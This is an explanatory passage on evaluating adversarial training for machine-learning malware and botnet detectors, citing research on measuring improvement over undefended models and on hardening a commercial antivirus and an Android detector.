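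Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues recommend judging a defence by how much it improves on the undefended model, not only by its final score. By this standard, raising the Neris detector from 0% to 100% is a much larger improvement than raising the Rbot detector from 84.85% to 100%. The binary PDFRate detector gained nothing from hardening because EvadeML could not evade it before hardening.

Training on the wrong examples may even do harm. Citing earlier research, *How to train your antivirus* (Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2024) warns that undisciplined adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to kinds of changes that the training did not cover. The researchers tried to harden a commercial antivirus company's model, which judges programs by their behaviour. Ordinary adversarial training could not be applied directly to it, so they worked with changes to the programs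 themselves.

A defender can check for this by testing the hardened model on real objects, whatever examples the training used. *DeepTrust* (2025), a paper on an Android malware detector, describes a competition with separate tracks for attacks on each detector's feature vectors and for modified apps.
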